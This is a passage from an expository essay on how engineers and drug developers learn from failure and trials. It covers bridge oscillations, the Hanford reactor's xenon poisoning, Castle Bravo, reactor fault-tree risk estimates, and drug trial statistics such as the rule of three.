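Physics textbooks long used Tacoma Narrows as an example of resonance, in which a regular push matches an object's natural frequency. Resonance makes a swing go higher when a parent pushes it at the right moments. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) traces this explanation of the collapse to a newspaper article published two days afterward. A classroom film and a widely used textbook spread it in the 1960s.

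A steady wind doesn't push at regular intervals, so resonance would require something to turn it into regular pushes. The usual candidate is vortex shedding, in which air flowing past an obstacle breaks into swirls that peel away at regular intervals. According to *Self-oscillation* (2011), the wind that day would have shed swirls about once a second, whereas the deck twisted once every five seconds. Daniel Green and William Unruh object in *Tacoma Bridge Failure* that simple resonance would also have required an implausibly exact wind speed. Olson and colleagues summarise a 1991 paper in which Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan argued that the twisting grew steadily as the wind got stronger, whereas a resonance would have peaked at one wind speed and then faded.

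The better explanation is that the deck's own motion set the rhythm:

1. The deck twists slightly, and the wind separates from its tilted edge and forms a large swirl.
2. The swirl changes the pressure on the deck and pushes it further.
3. The deck springs back, and the swirls now push it in the direction in which it is already turning.
4. The next twist is larger, so it produces stronger swirls.

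The wind acts on the bridge like a parent who pushes a swing whenever the child is moving away. The swing's own motion sets the timing of the pushes.

In a simplified form, close to one that MIT OpenCourseWare teaches, the angle of twist $\theta$ obeys

$$\ddot{\theta} + (b - a)\,\dot{\theta} + \omega^2 \theta = 0$$

where $\omega$ sets the natural frequency, $b$ measures how quickly friction in the structure drains energy from the motion, and $a$ measures how quickly the wind feeds energy in. The size of the oscillation changes as $e^{(a-b)t/2}$. In a light wind $a$ is smaller than $b$ and any twist dies away. Once the wind is strong enough for $a$ to exceed $b$, even a tiny twist grows exponentially. Engineers call this negative damping. If each twist were 5% larger than the last, the motion would double in about 14 twists, or 70 seconds at the rate observed at Tacoma.

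Nobody has fully settled why the motion switched so abruptly from waves to twisting. The 1941 board thought the twisting probably started when a band holding the north cable at mid-span slipped. *Torsional instability in suspension bridges* (2015) quotes Scanlan's remark that "some fortuitous condition" had changed the motion, and takes this as an admission that explanations based on wind alone are incomplete. Engineers can prevent this kind of failure without agreeing on exactly how it began.

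### The Millennium Bridge, 2000

Engineers had long worried about people marching in step on footbridges, and designed for the up-and-down force. But walkers also push sideways, alternately with the left and right foot. The sideways force is about a tenth as large, and designers assumed that in a crowd it would mostly cancel out.

London's Millennium Bridge is a very shallow suspension footbridge across the Thames, with a main span of 144 metres. It opened on 10 June 2000 and at times carried as many as 2,000 people. It swayed sideways so much that people had trouble keeping their balance. Penn State's *Millennium Bridge Performance Issues* reports that it closed on 12 June.

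The engineers then measured how the bridge moved as crowds walked across it. They found a simple rule, which Ingenia's *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge* gives as $F = KV$. The average sideways force from one walker, $F$, is proportional to the sideways velocity of the deck, $V$, with $K$ a constant. With $N$ people on the bridge, the total push is $NKV$. The structure's own damping resists with a force $cV$, where $c$ measures how strong the damping is. The sway dies out while $NK$ is smaller than $c$, and grows once the crowd exceeds

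$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{c}{K}$$

In the tests, the threshold was about 160 people. A trial with 100 walkers would have revealed very little, because the bridge hardly moves below the threshold.

Since $N_{\text{crit}}$ rises in proportion to the damping $c$, the engineers fitted 91 dampers, some of which work like a car's shock absorbers, and the bridge reopened in February 2002. *The London Millennium Footbridge*, the engineers' own paper, reports that the new damping was more than 20% of critical, the amount that would stop a disturbed deck from swinging at all. If the original damping was around 1% of critical, the threshold rose from 160 people to more than 3,000.

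Many scientists concluded that the sway was caused by people falling into step with the moving deck and with one another. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021) argue in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* that walking in step is a result of the sway and isn't needed to start it. To walk straight on a deck that is moving right, a person has to step left relative to the deck, which pushes it further right. Each walker therefore adds a little negative damping on average, whatever the timing of their steps.

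This explains why a crowd's pushes don't cancel. If 160 people walk with random timing, their ordinary sideways pushes add up to only about the force of 13 people in step ($\sqrt{160}$). But all 160 also react to the same deck, and those reactions add up in full.

Belykh and colleagues reviewed about 30 bridges that crowds had caused to sway, and found little evidence of people walking in step. Video analysis of Japan's Toda Park Bridge suggested that 20% or less of the crowd did so. The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol swayed in two ways at once, neither of which matched the average walking rhythm. Their formula also predicted the crowd size at which swaying began in three computer models. Walkers add energy to a bridge only on average, since treadmill tests show that they take energy out at some combinations of frequencies. There seems to be good evidence that crowds can make a bridge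 sway without synchronising their steps, though synchronisation may strengthen or weaken the sway once it has begun.

The earliest of those 30 cases dates from 1972. *Vibration of the London Millennium Bridge* (Newland, 2003) describes the phenomenon as previously documented but not well known. In 1999 the Passerelle Solférino, a new footbridge in Paris, swayed on its opening day and closed at once. Its builders had tested it with 150 people dancing to a beat, but that test didn't reveal how the bridge would behave under a walking crowd.

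### Does a major bridge fail every thirty years?

Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents and picked out the major bridge failures: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940, and, in 1970, two box girder bridges, Milford Haven in Wales and West Gate in Melbourne. The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. They suggested that thirty years might be long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, so that young designers inherit a method without knowing its limits. They offered the timing only as "a point for discussion".

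In *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), Petroski describes a cycle in which success emboldens designers until a bridge fails, after which they proceed cautiously with a new type of bridge and succeed again. In 1993 he suggested that the next major failure would come around 2000 and would most likely involve a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to the towers. His later account of the reasons appears in AISC (2006). Engineers had first meant the type for spans up to 1,200 feet, but by the 1990s spans were approaching 3,000 feet, and the cables often vibrated unexpectedly in wind and rain.

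The regularity is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Sibly and Walker had many accidents to choose from. If the first and last dates are fixed and the other three fall at random between them, the chance that every gap will be at least 28 years is $(11/123)^3$, or about 1 in 1,400. But just 20 randomly timed failures between 1847 and 1970 would give 1,140 different sets of three, and on average 0.8 of them would be at least this regular. Sibly and Walker's choice was not completely free, because they had a criterion other than the date, namely that an accepted design had met a new kind of behaviour.

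But they applied it rather loosely. None of the Tay Bridge's individual spans was longer than engineers had built before, and the head of the inquiry called the bridge badly designed, badly constructed and badly maintained. The series omits the Silver Bridge between Ohio and West Virginia, which fell in 1967 and killed 46 people. US Deadly Events' *1967 — Dec 15, Silver Bridge Collapse* gives the official finding that a crack had grown over 40 years through forms of corrosion not known to occur in such conditions when engineers designed the bridge. This behaviour was new, but it resulted from the bridge's age rather than from a longer span.

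Petroski's forecast did no better on a strict reading. By 2004 no completed cable-stayed bridge had failed catastrophically, and he proposed that the swaying footbridges in Paris and London fulfilled the prediction instead. When the I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he said in Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse. Kind Of* that the date "might still be in the range". He later excluded the collapse because it was caused by undersized connecting plates. If a failure can come seven years early or late and still count as a success, the window covers about half of every thirty-year cycle. A cable-stayed bridge fell in Genoa in 2018, but it was 51 years old and investigators blamed corrosion.

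The dates therefore have little predictive value, and another failure around 2030 would add only one data point. The mechanism has better support. Sibly listed warning signs that an engineer can check, such as longer or more slender spans, growing confidence in analysis and shrinking safety margins. The footbridges fitted that description fairly well, yet Petroski had expected a different type of bridge to fail. He could use Sibly's list to see what to worry about, but not to predict which bridge would fail or how.

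### Wind tunnels and collapse statistics

The bridge that replaced Tacoma Narrows in 1950 has open trusses 33 feet deep and gratings in the deck that let air through. Since then, designers of suspension bridges have streamlined the deck, stiffened it against twisting, or both. WSDOT reports that the United States government requires a wind-tunnel test of a model before it will fund a bridge. A model can fail without hurting anyone, so engineers can now run a trial before they build. None of the later failures that Sibly, Walker and Petroski discuss repeated the one at Tacoma. But a wind tunnel would not have revealed the problem with the Millennium Bridge, because wind did not cause it.

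The overall reliability of bridges is harder to judge. Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists 108 failures in the United States, and gives the cause of the Tacoma Narrows failure as "limited knowledge". Without a measure of exposure, such as the number of bridges in use, the list can't show whether bridges, like steamboats, have become safer.

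## Nuclear reactors and weapons: calculation where trials are few

The first nuclear engineers understood the theory behind their machines much better than boiler makers or bridge designers had. Physicists could measure how readily a material absorbed neutrons and use that to calculate how large a reactor had to be. But nuclear engineers also had less room for trial and error, because reactors are expensive and one bad failure can contaminate a whole region. They had to learn from calculation much of what steamboat builders had learned from burst boilers, so it mattered a great deal whether the calculations left anything out.

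### The Hanford B Reactor, 1944

A reactor runs on a chain reaction. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons, and some of these split further nuclei. The power stays level when each split leads, on average, to exactly one more. Anything that absorbs neutrons without splitting slows the reaction.

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, was the first large reactor for making plutonium. The Department of Energy's *B Reactor* gives its design output as 250,000 kilowatts, compared with 1,000 for the earlier X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge. Its fuel sat in 2,004 aluminium tubes that ran through a 1,200-ton cylinder of graphite.

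Operators started the reactor on 26 September 1944, and the next day it shut down on its own. "Everybody stood around and stared," the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled, quoted in Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues worked through the night and traced the problem to xenon-135, a gas that forms as the reactor runs. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the xenon absorbed so many neutrons that the chain reaction died away. With the reactor off, the xenon decayed, with a half-life of about nine hours, and the reaction could start again.

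A reactor that runs at higher power makes xenon faster. According to *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* in Physics Today, nobody could have observed the effect at the power levels of earlier reactors. Builders of long bridges had met the same problem. But the effect was not a complete surprise, because the physicist John Wheeler had warned that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons in this way. He could not say beforehand which product would do so, or how strongly.

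The reactor recovered because DuPont, the chemical company that built it, had put in more tubes than the physicists' calculations required. According to an engineering society's booklet quoted in *How Did Hanford's 100-B Reactor Overcome Xenon Poisoning During WWII?*, operators started with 1,500 tubes and then added fuel to 500 more around the edge. Some of the scientists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Physics Today credits the extra tubes to an engineer named Worthington, who allowed a one-third margin, as chemical engineers normally did. Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* credits his colleague George Graves, whose fellow engineers wrote a poem about his demand for "stuff to spare". By November the reactor was running smoothly.

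The margin was only just large enough. Physics Today reports that the power levelled out with about 1,950 tubes in use, so the engineers needed about nine-tenths of the spare ones. A margin of a quarter would have given them 1,875 tubes, too few for full power. A DuPont veteran interviewed by the Nuclear Museum thought that without room for more fuel the reactor could not have made plutonium at the planned rate of 250 grams a day. Less xenon builds up at lower power, so this seems more plausible than Physics Today's suggestion that the reactor might not have worked at all.

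An engineer can add a safety margin without knowing what will go wrong, but the margin works only if the unknown effect is smaller than the margin and acts in the direction it covers. Spare fuel could make up for lost neutrons, but it would have been useless if the unforeseen effect had produced extra neutrons.

### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested its first deliverable hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* says the designers expected the explosion to equal five or six million tons of TNT. It equalled 15 million, about 1,000 times the Hiroshima bomb. The fuel contained two isotopes (variants) of lithium, and the designers had treated one as practically inert. It reacted too, and added far more energy than they had allowed for.

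The explosion also produced much more fallout than scientists had predicted, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Castle Bravo* (2017). Wind carried radioactive debris over inhabited atolls to the east and over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Fukuryu Maru* ("Lucky Dragon"). All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. American forces evacuated the people of Rongelap Atoll about two days after the test, by which time many already had radiation sickness. Thyroid tumours began to appear among them about nine years later.

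In May 1954 a group of Marshall Islanders petitioned for an end to nuclear tests in the area. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, a collection of declassified documents, shows that American officials delayed residents' return to Rongelap because conditions there were unsafe, and considered compensating Japan and the islanders.

At both Hanford and Bikini, a good theory led to a wrong prediction because it left something out or gave it too little weight. The consequences differed mainly because the Hanford error stopped the reactor, while the Bikini error made the explosion larger. Operators could shut down a reactor, think overnight and load more fuel, but nobody could interrupt an explosion. A margin of a third, like DuPont's, would also have been far too small at Bikini, where the yield was at least two and a half times the forecast.

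### How fault trees multiply

Operators of nuclear power stations cannot deliberately melt down reactors to measure the risk of an accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an early attempt to estimate that risk by other means. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact number.

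Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability of an accident, such as the loss of all cooling, by working backwards to the combinations of faults that would cause it. If any one of several rare faults is enough to cause the accident, their probabilities roughly add up. If several independent faults must occur together, their probabilities multiply. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives an example from 1966, when General Electric reasoned that each of three major subsystems would fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together once in a million years ($0.01^3$).

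A shared cause breaks the multiplication. Suppose that each of $n$ backup systems fails with probability $p$, and that a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from something that disables all of them at once, such as a flood or a faulty batch of valves. The chance of losing every system is then roughly

$$P \approx \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^n$$

If $p = 0.01$, $n = 3$ and one failure in ten is shared, the first term is 0.001 and the second is less than 0.000001. The total risk is about 1,000 times what General Electric's method would give. A fourth system would make the second term about a hundred times smaller but would hardly change the total.

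The Fukushima power station in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each had a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures were independent, the chance of losing exactly 12 generators in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion. A single tsunami disabled 12 of them on 11 March 2011.

Raju's calculation oversimplifies what analysts do, because they know that failures can share a cause. The American regulator's 1975 study included an appendix on shared causes. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, report that later analysts also allowed for such causes by estimating the fraction $\beta$ of a system that would be affected. But those analysts usually studied one reactor at a time and treated the plant as largely closed off from its surroundings. Such an analysis leaves out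 a wave that floods several reactors on the same site, however carefully someone has estimated $\beta$.

### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree methods that also suited reactors. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recounts how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) hoped to use these methods to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the AEC directed the three-year, $3 million project that produced the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

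Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt each year. In a core melt, the fuel overheats and melts, which can release large amounts of radioactive material inside the plant and sometimes outside it. With 100 reactors running, as the team expected by about 1980, the chance of a melt somewhere in the country would be 1 in 200 per year.

Critics attacked the study at once. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its figures. The NRC then withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimates reliable.

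In March 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. The accident revived the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had anticipated this kind of failure. Engineers had mostly worried about the sudden break of a large pipe. In a later FAQ, the NRC points out that the study had found small leaks potentially more important, and had also drawn attention to human error and to failures with a shared cause.

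Fault trees turned out to be better at finding failure modes than at estimating how often they would occur. According to the NRC, they were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but the probabilities engineers calculated with them were realistic only if the engineers had enough data and had imagined all the important ways a meltdown could happen. Analysts later identified the loss of all electrical power as a major danger, and in 1988 the NRC required American plants to be able to withstand it for a limited time. The same kind of failure caused three reactors to melt down at Fukushima in 2011.

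### Predicted and actual core melts

By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been 0.7 melts. But five power reactors had melted or partly melted in three well-known accidents: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima.

If reactors failed independently at the predicted rate, the chance of five or more melts would be about 1 in 1,100. But one tsunami caused three of the five, all at Fukushima. If Fukushima counts as a single event, the chance of three or more events is about 1 in 27, which is surprising but not extraordinary. Raju counts all three Fukushima reactors because each also contributed to the total years of operation. That is sensible for estimating how often an average reactor melts, but the three melts are closer to a single observation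 when judging how confidently one can reject the prediction.

Another objection is that Rasmussen's team studied only two American designs, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design with little in common with either. The NRC counts one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years of comparable American operation. The study's rate implies 0.19 accidents over that period, or about a 17% chance of at least one, so American experience alone is consistent with the 1975 figure. Fukushima is harder to exclude than Chernobyl because its reactors belonged to one of the two types the team studied, though they were on a different coast and under a different regulator.

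Researchers have since estimated the rate directly from accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, count four accidents, treating Fukushima as one and including a 1967 accident at Chapelcross in Scotland. The NRC cites a 2012 estimate by Kaiser that counts only the three famous accidents. The NRC also calculates an interval from a list by Thomas Cochran, who counted the Fukushima reactors separately and included Fermi 1, an early American reactor.

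| Estimate | Accidents counted | Reactor-years per accident | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4, worldwide | 3,700 | 1,442 to 13,548 (95%) |
| Kaiser | 3, worldwide | 5,000 | 1,600 to 23,000 (95%) |
| NRC, from Cochran's list | 6, worldwide | 2,600 | 1,400 to 5,000 (90%) |
| NRC, American reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 1,250 to 100,000 (90%) |

The study's figure of 20,000 lies outside Rose and Sweeting's interval but just inside Kaiser's, and their counts differ mainly by one partial melt in Scotland. All four central estimates are still four to eight times worse than the study's. The 1975 figure was probably too optimistic for the world's reactors as built and run, though it may have been about right for the American ones.

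The estimates also depend on how much weight to give recent events, and with so few accidents, the choice of model can matter more than the data. *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2014) compares four statistical models. In the simplest, which assumes a constant accident rate, Fukushima raised the estimated rate by 8%. In a model that gives recent years more weight, it raised the rate about 44-fold. The paper's estimates for 2011 range from about one accident in 31,000 reactor-years, in a model with a steady trend over time, to about one in 500.

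The lack of data could also make people too confident. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the study's predictions with the experience of light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. It concluded that the study could not have underestimated the probability of a core melt. Three light-water reactors later melted down at Fukushima.

### Newer risk figures

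The NRC objects to all estimates that divide accidents by reactor-years, because they treat reactors as interchangeable. Plants differ in design, location and operation, and many have improved since the early accidents. The NRC collected operators' calculations for 61 American reactors, most of them from 2008 or later. The results ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. The median is the same as the 1975 figure, but the two are not directly comparable because plants have changed and the newer figures include hazards such as fires and earthquakes.

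Manufacturers claim much lower accident rates for new designs. Raju quotes one core-damage accident in about 1.4 million reactor-years for the European EPR and one in about 2 million for the American AP1000. He argues that past experience rules out such figures. He counts eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years, including smaller melts in France and East Germany, and calculates a chance of about 5 in $10^{24}$ that the EPR figure is right. If Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance rises to 3 in $10^{18}$.

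These tiny probabilities are weaker evidence than they seem, because they apply only if a new reactor has the same accident rate as the average old one, which its manufacturer denies. When Raju repeats the calculation with safety improving over time, the chance stays below 1 in 10 billion. But he assumes that safety improved at most 50-fold over the industry's history, while the EPR figure would require an accident rate more than 500 times lower than the historical average. His assumption therefore largely rules out the manufacturer's claim before he looks at any accidents.

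The manufacturers cannot confirm their figures from experience either. If a reactor design runs for $T$ reactor-years without an accident, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about $3/T$. Confirming the AP1000 figure would take nearly six million reactor-years without core damage, or about 13,000 years if all of the world's 440 or so reactors were AP1000s.

Analysts can check some of the numbers in a fault tree, because pumps and valves fail often enough to count. The NRC describes a comparison of calculated and observed reliability for five types of safety system. The two agreed reasonably well for four, and there was too little operating data to judge the fifth. Some early analysts had overestimated how often things would start to go wrong. Estimating the risk for the whole plant is more doubtful, because a forgotten combination of failures can add more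 risk than everything in the tree.

Duffey (2024), in *Risk-Informing Nuclear Reactor Safety*, tried to estimate the chance of core damage without listing every possible cause. Floods, fires, storms and cyber attacks can damage a core by cutting off power and cooling, so he used data on how long severe power losses have lasted, including losses outside the nuclear industry. His estimate was 2 to 200 times higher than those in recent licensing applications. It is rough and not specific to any reactor design, but it suggests that the published figures are less certain than their decimal places make them look.

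A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, however, found that Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all began with events that designers had not been required to plan for, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The committee recommended more use of modern risk assessment, because a rule that covers only specified accidents leaves out even more than a fault tree does.

### How bad the accidents were

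Sornette and colleagues looked beyond core melts to 99 nuclear incidents from 1952 to 2009 that each killed someone or caused more than $50,000 of damage. They found that the chance of an incident costing at least $S$ was roughly proportional to $S^{-0.7}$. Incidents at least ten times as costly were therefore still about a fifth as common ($10^{-0.7} \approx 0.2$). They concluded that the usual risk curves, from the 1970s, underestimated the frequency of events costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100.

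When costs follow this pattern, past averages are a poor guide to future ones. Incidents that cost ten times as much happen about a fifth as often, so the rare large accidents account for more of the total damage than the common small ones. The average falls during a long period without a large accident, and then a single accident can cost more than all the earlier ones.

Some evidence suggests that operators learned to prevent incidents. Sornette and colleagues found that the incident rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl. Rose and Sweeting, who used much the same data, estimated a decline from 0.01 incidents per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. They saw no clear improvement in a shorter list from a newspaper, and they warned that both lists are incomplete. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes its incident reports public for only twelve months.

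Incidents became rarer, but the ratio of large losses to small ones stayed about the same across the periods that Sornette and colleagues examined. They inferred that operators had become better at preventing incidents but not at keeping them from growing. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* describes a forecast, based on a similar analysis, of at least a 50% chance of another accident as costly as Chernobyl within 30 to 60 years.

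## Medicines: what staged trials find and what they miss

Drug developers have less theory to rely on than nuclear engineers, but they can run many more trials. Nobody can reliably calculate what a new molecule will do in a human body, so companies test it on cells, then on animals, then on increasing numbers of people. They test in this order so that the worst failures appear while few people are exposed to them.

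### From screening to surveillance

Developers often begin by screening many compounds for one that acts on a chosen target, such as a protein involved in a disease. Screening selects compounds by a proxy score, since one that blocks a protein in a dish may do nothing for a patient. The best candidates go on to animal tests and then to three phases of human trials, which *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* outlines. If regulators approve the drug, doctors and patients can report any harm they suspect it caused.

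| Stage | Who or what receives the drug | What it can reveal | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | Cells, tissues, animals | Poisonous effects that animals share with people | Effects peculiar to humans |
| Phase I | A few people, usually healthy, at rising doses | Quick and frequent reactions | Whether the drug helps anyone |
| Phase II | A small group of patients | Signs that it works, and a suitable dose | Uncommon harms |
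| Phase III | A larger group of patients, at the intended dose | Average benefit and common side effects | Rare or slow harms |
| After approval | Everyone who takes it | Rare harms, if someone suspects the drug | Harms that look like ordinary illness |

One round of designing and testing a drug can take more than a decade. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) gives 8 to 10 years from the first human dose to approval, and an average of 14 years from the initial idea to launch. If a chemist alters the molecule after a failed trial, the result is a new drug that must go through the tests again.

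### How many drugs reach approval

Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* uses industry data from 2014 to 2023. It reports that 47% of drugs passed Phase I, 28% of those passed Phase II, 55% of the remainder passed Phase III, and regulators approved 92% of the drugs that companies then submitted. The chance of getting through all four steps was

$$0.47 \times 0.28 \times 0.55 \times 0.92 \approx 0.067$$

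or about 1 in 15.

Schuhmacher and colleagues arrived at roughly twice that figure. They counted 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies had tested between 2006 and 2022, and 274 approvals. The average company succeeded 14.3% of the time, with a range from 8% to 23%. (Pooling all the companies gives 13.1%, because some of the largest ones did worse than average.)

Much of the gap probably arises because the studies counted different things. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* explains that the 6.7% comes from 10,954 pairings of a drug with a disease. If a company tests one drug against four diseases and wins approval for one, that is one success in four attempts by this method, but one in one by Schuhmacher's.

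By either count, someone who predicted that every drug entering human trials would fail would be right at least 85% of the time without knowing any biology. Predicting which drugs will succeed is much harder. Companies choose these candidates carefully and spend heavily on them, yet most still fail. Companies drop some of them because they seem unlikely to make money. But the lowest pass rate is in Phase II, usually the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients, so a large share of the failures seem to happen because researchers misjudge what will treat a disease.

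Early results from drugs designed with AI show a similar pattern. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis of molecules from companies built around AI, in which 80–90% passed Phase I but only about 40% passed Phase II. Phase I mainly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body handles it, while Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The analysis covered about sixty molecules, too few to show whether 40% is really better than Norstella's 28%. IQVIA (2026), which sells research services to drug companies, reports a Phase I success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small firms.

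The industry's total output is easier to forecast because forecasters don't need to know which drugs will make it up. Companies launched 79 new active substances worldwide in 2025 and 388 over five years. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) projects 70 to 80 launches a year for the next five years, based on the drugs now in late trials and past success rates.

### The rule of three

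Suppose that a drug causes some harm in a fraction $p$ of patients. The chance that $n$ patients all escape it is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no cases, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, the same 95% limit that applied to reactors without accidents. If none of $n$ patients suffers a harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. They credited it to the statistician Hanley and advised using it when $n$ is above 30.

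For a trial of 3,000 patients, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of not appearing in the trial. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of not appearing, but if a million people took the drug, it would affect about 100 of them.

Many trials are smaller than that. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind American approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. With 1,000 patients the limit is 3 in 1,000, and it applies only to harms that appear within those months, so a trial of this length would miss a harm that takes decades to appear.

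The rule also assumes that doctors will recognise a single case as the drug's effect. That is reasonable for a strange new illness but not for a heart attack. Suppose a trial has two groups of 1,500 patients, one of which takes the drug, and 1% of patients would have a heart attack anyway. Each group can expect about 15 heart attacks, and chance alone will often make the groups differ by five or more. A drug that caused heart attacks in another 5 patients per 1,000 would add only seven or eight cases, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Yet this rate is five times the limit that the rule of three gives for 3,000 patients.

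Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold from 1999 to 2004, caused this kind of harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* describes a later trial that found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. More than 80 million people had taken the drug by the time it left the market. If they all had the same risk as the trial's patients, it would have caused about 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes, though the true number depends on how long people took it. Voluntary reports are a poor way to find such harms, because doctors seldom suspect a drug when an older patient has a heart attack. The same paper cites an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

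### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s. It also relieved nausea, so doctors gave it to pregnant women with morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that companies sold it in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free samples for their patients.

The evidence for thalidomide's safety came from a few animal studies, which used only rodents, according to *Thalidomide-Revisited*. *New insight into teratogenic effects of (S)-thalidomide in zebrafish embryos* notes that nobody had observed birth defects in mice or rats before the launch, and that researchers found them in rabbits and chicks only later. It is still disputed whether the company tested pregnant animals and how much it knew.

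Testing the drug on more adults would not have helped. *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about the American doctor who investigated the disaster in Europe, explains that thalidomide stops an embryo's arms and legs from forming if the mother takes it between about day 35 and day 49 of pregnancy. In the rule of three, $n$ therefore counts only women who took it during those two weeks. If a trial includes none, $n$ is zero and the trial puts no limit on the risk to embryos.

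Doctors in Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium began to see babies whose hands were attached directly to their shoulders. They considered heredity, pollution and radiation from nuclear tests as possible causes. In November 1961 the German physician Widukind Lenz linked the defects to thalidomide, and William McBride suggested the link in Australia at about the same time. Germany and several other countries took the drug off the market in 1961 and 1962. By then, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*, about 10,000 affected children had been born.

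The harm was visible at birth, but doctors found the cause only after about four years of widespread use. They might have taken far longer if the defect had been more common before the drug. A drug that slightly increased the rate of a common birth defect would have produced no obvious cluster for Lenz to investigate.

The United States largely escaped thalidomide's birth defects because of a different side effect. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes a letter to the British Medical Journal from Leslie Florence, whose patients had developed tingling in their feet and hands after taking thalidomide for eight months to two years. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held back approval over this nerve damage in adults. The delay also protected people from the birth defects, which the FDA did not yet know about, much as DuPont's spare tubes had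 made up for an effect that its engineers hadn't identified.

In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver–Harris Amendments, which required companies to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and to obtain the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not by itself have kept it off the market. But the law made controlled human trials a normal part of drug development, and such trials can also reveal common harms.

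There is still disagreement about whether better animal tests would have prevented the disaster. *Are animal models predictive for humans?* argues that they would not, even with today's data. Almost any drug causes birth defects in some species at some dose, so regulators would have learned nothing about the risk to humans from a bad result in rabbits and a good one in rats. The paper adds that doctors tell pregnant women to avoid nearly all inessential drugs anyway. The conflicting results are a fair reason not to treat the rabbit result as a prediction, but the claim that better tests would not have prevented the disaster seems too strong. Around 1960, doctors were giving thalidomide to pregnant women as a safe remedy for nausea, and one alarming study might well have made them hesitate.

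### TGN1412

TGN1412 was an antibody, a protein that attaches to one kind of molecule. It attached to CD28, a molecule on the immune system's T cells, and activated those cells unusually strongly. The company TeGenero hoped to use it against leukaemia and diseases in which the immune system attacks the body. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that, after studies in mice, researchers expected the drug mainly to produce regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system.

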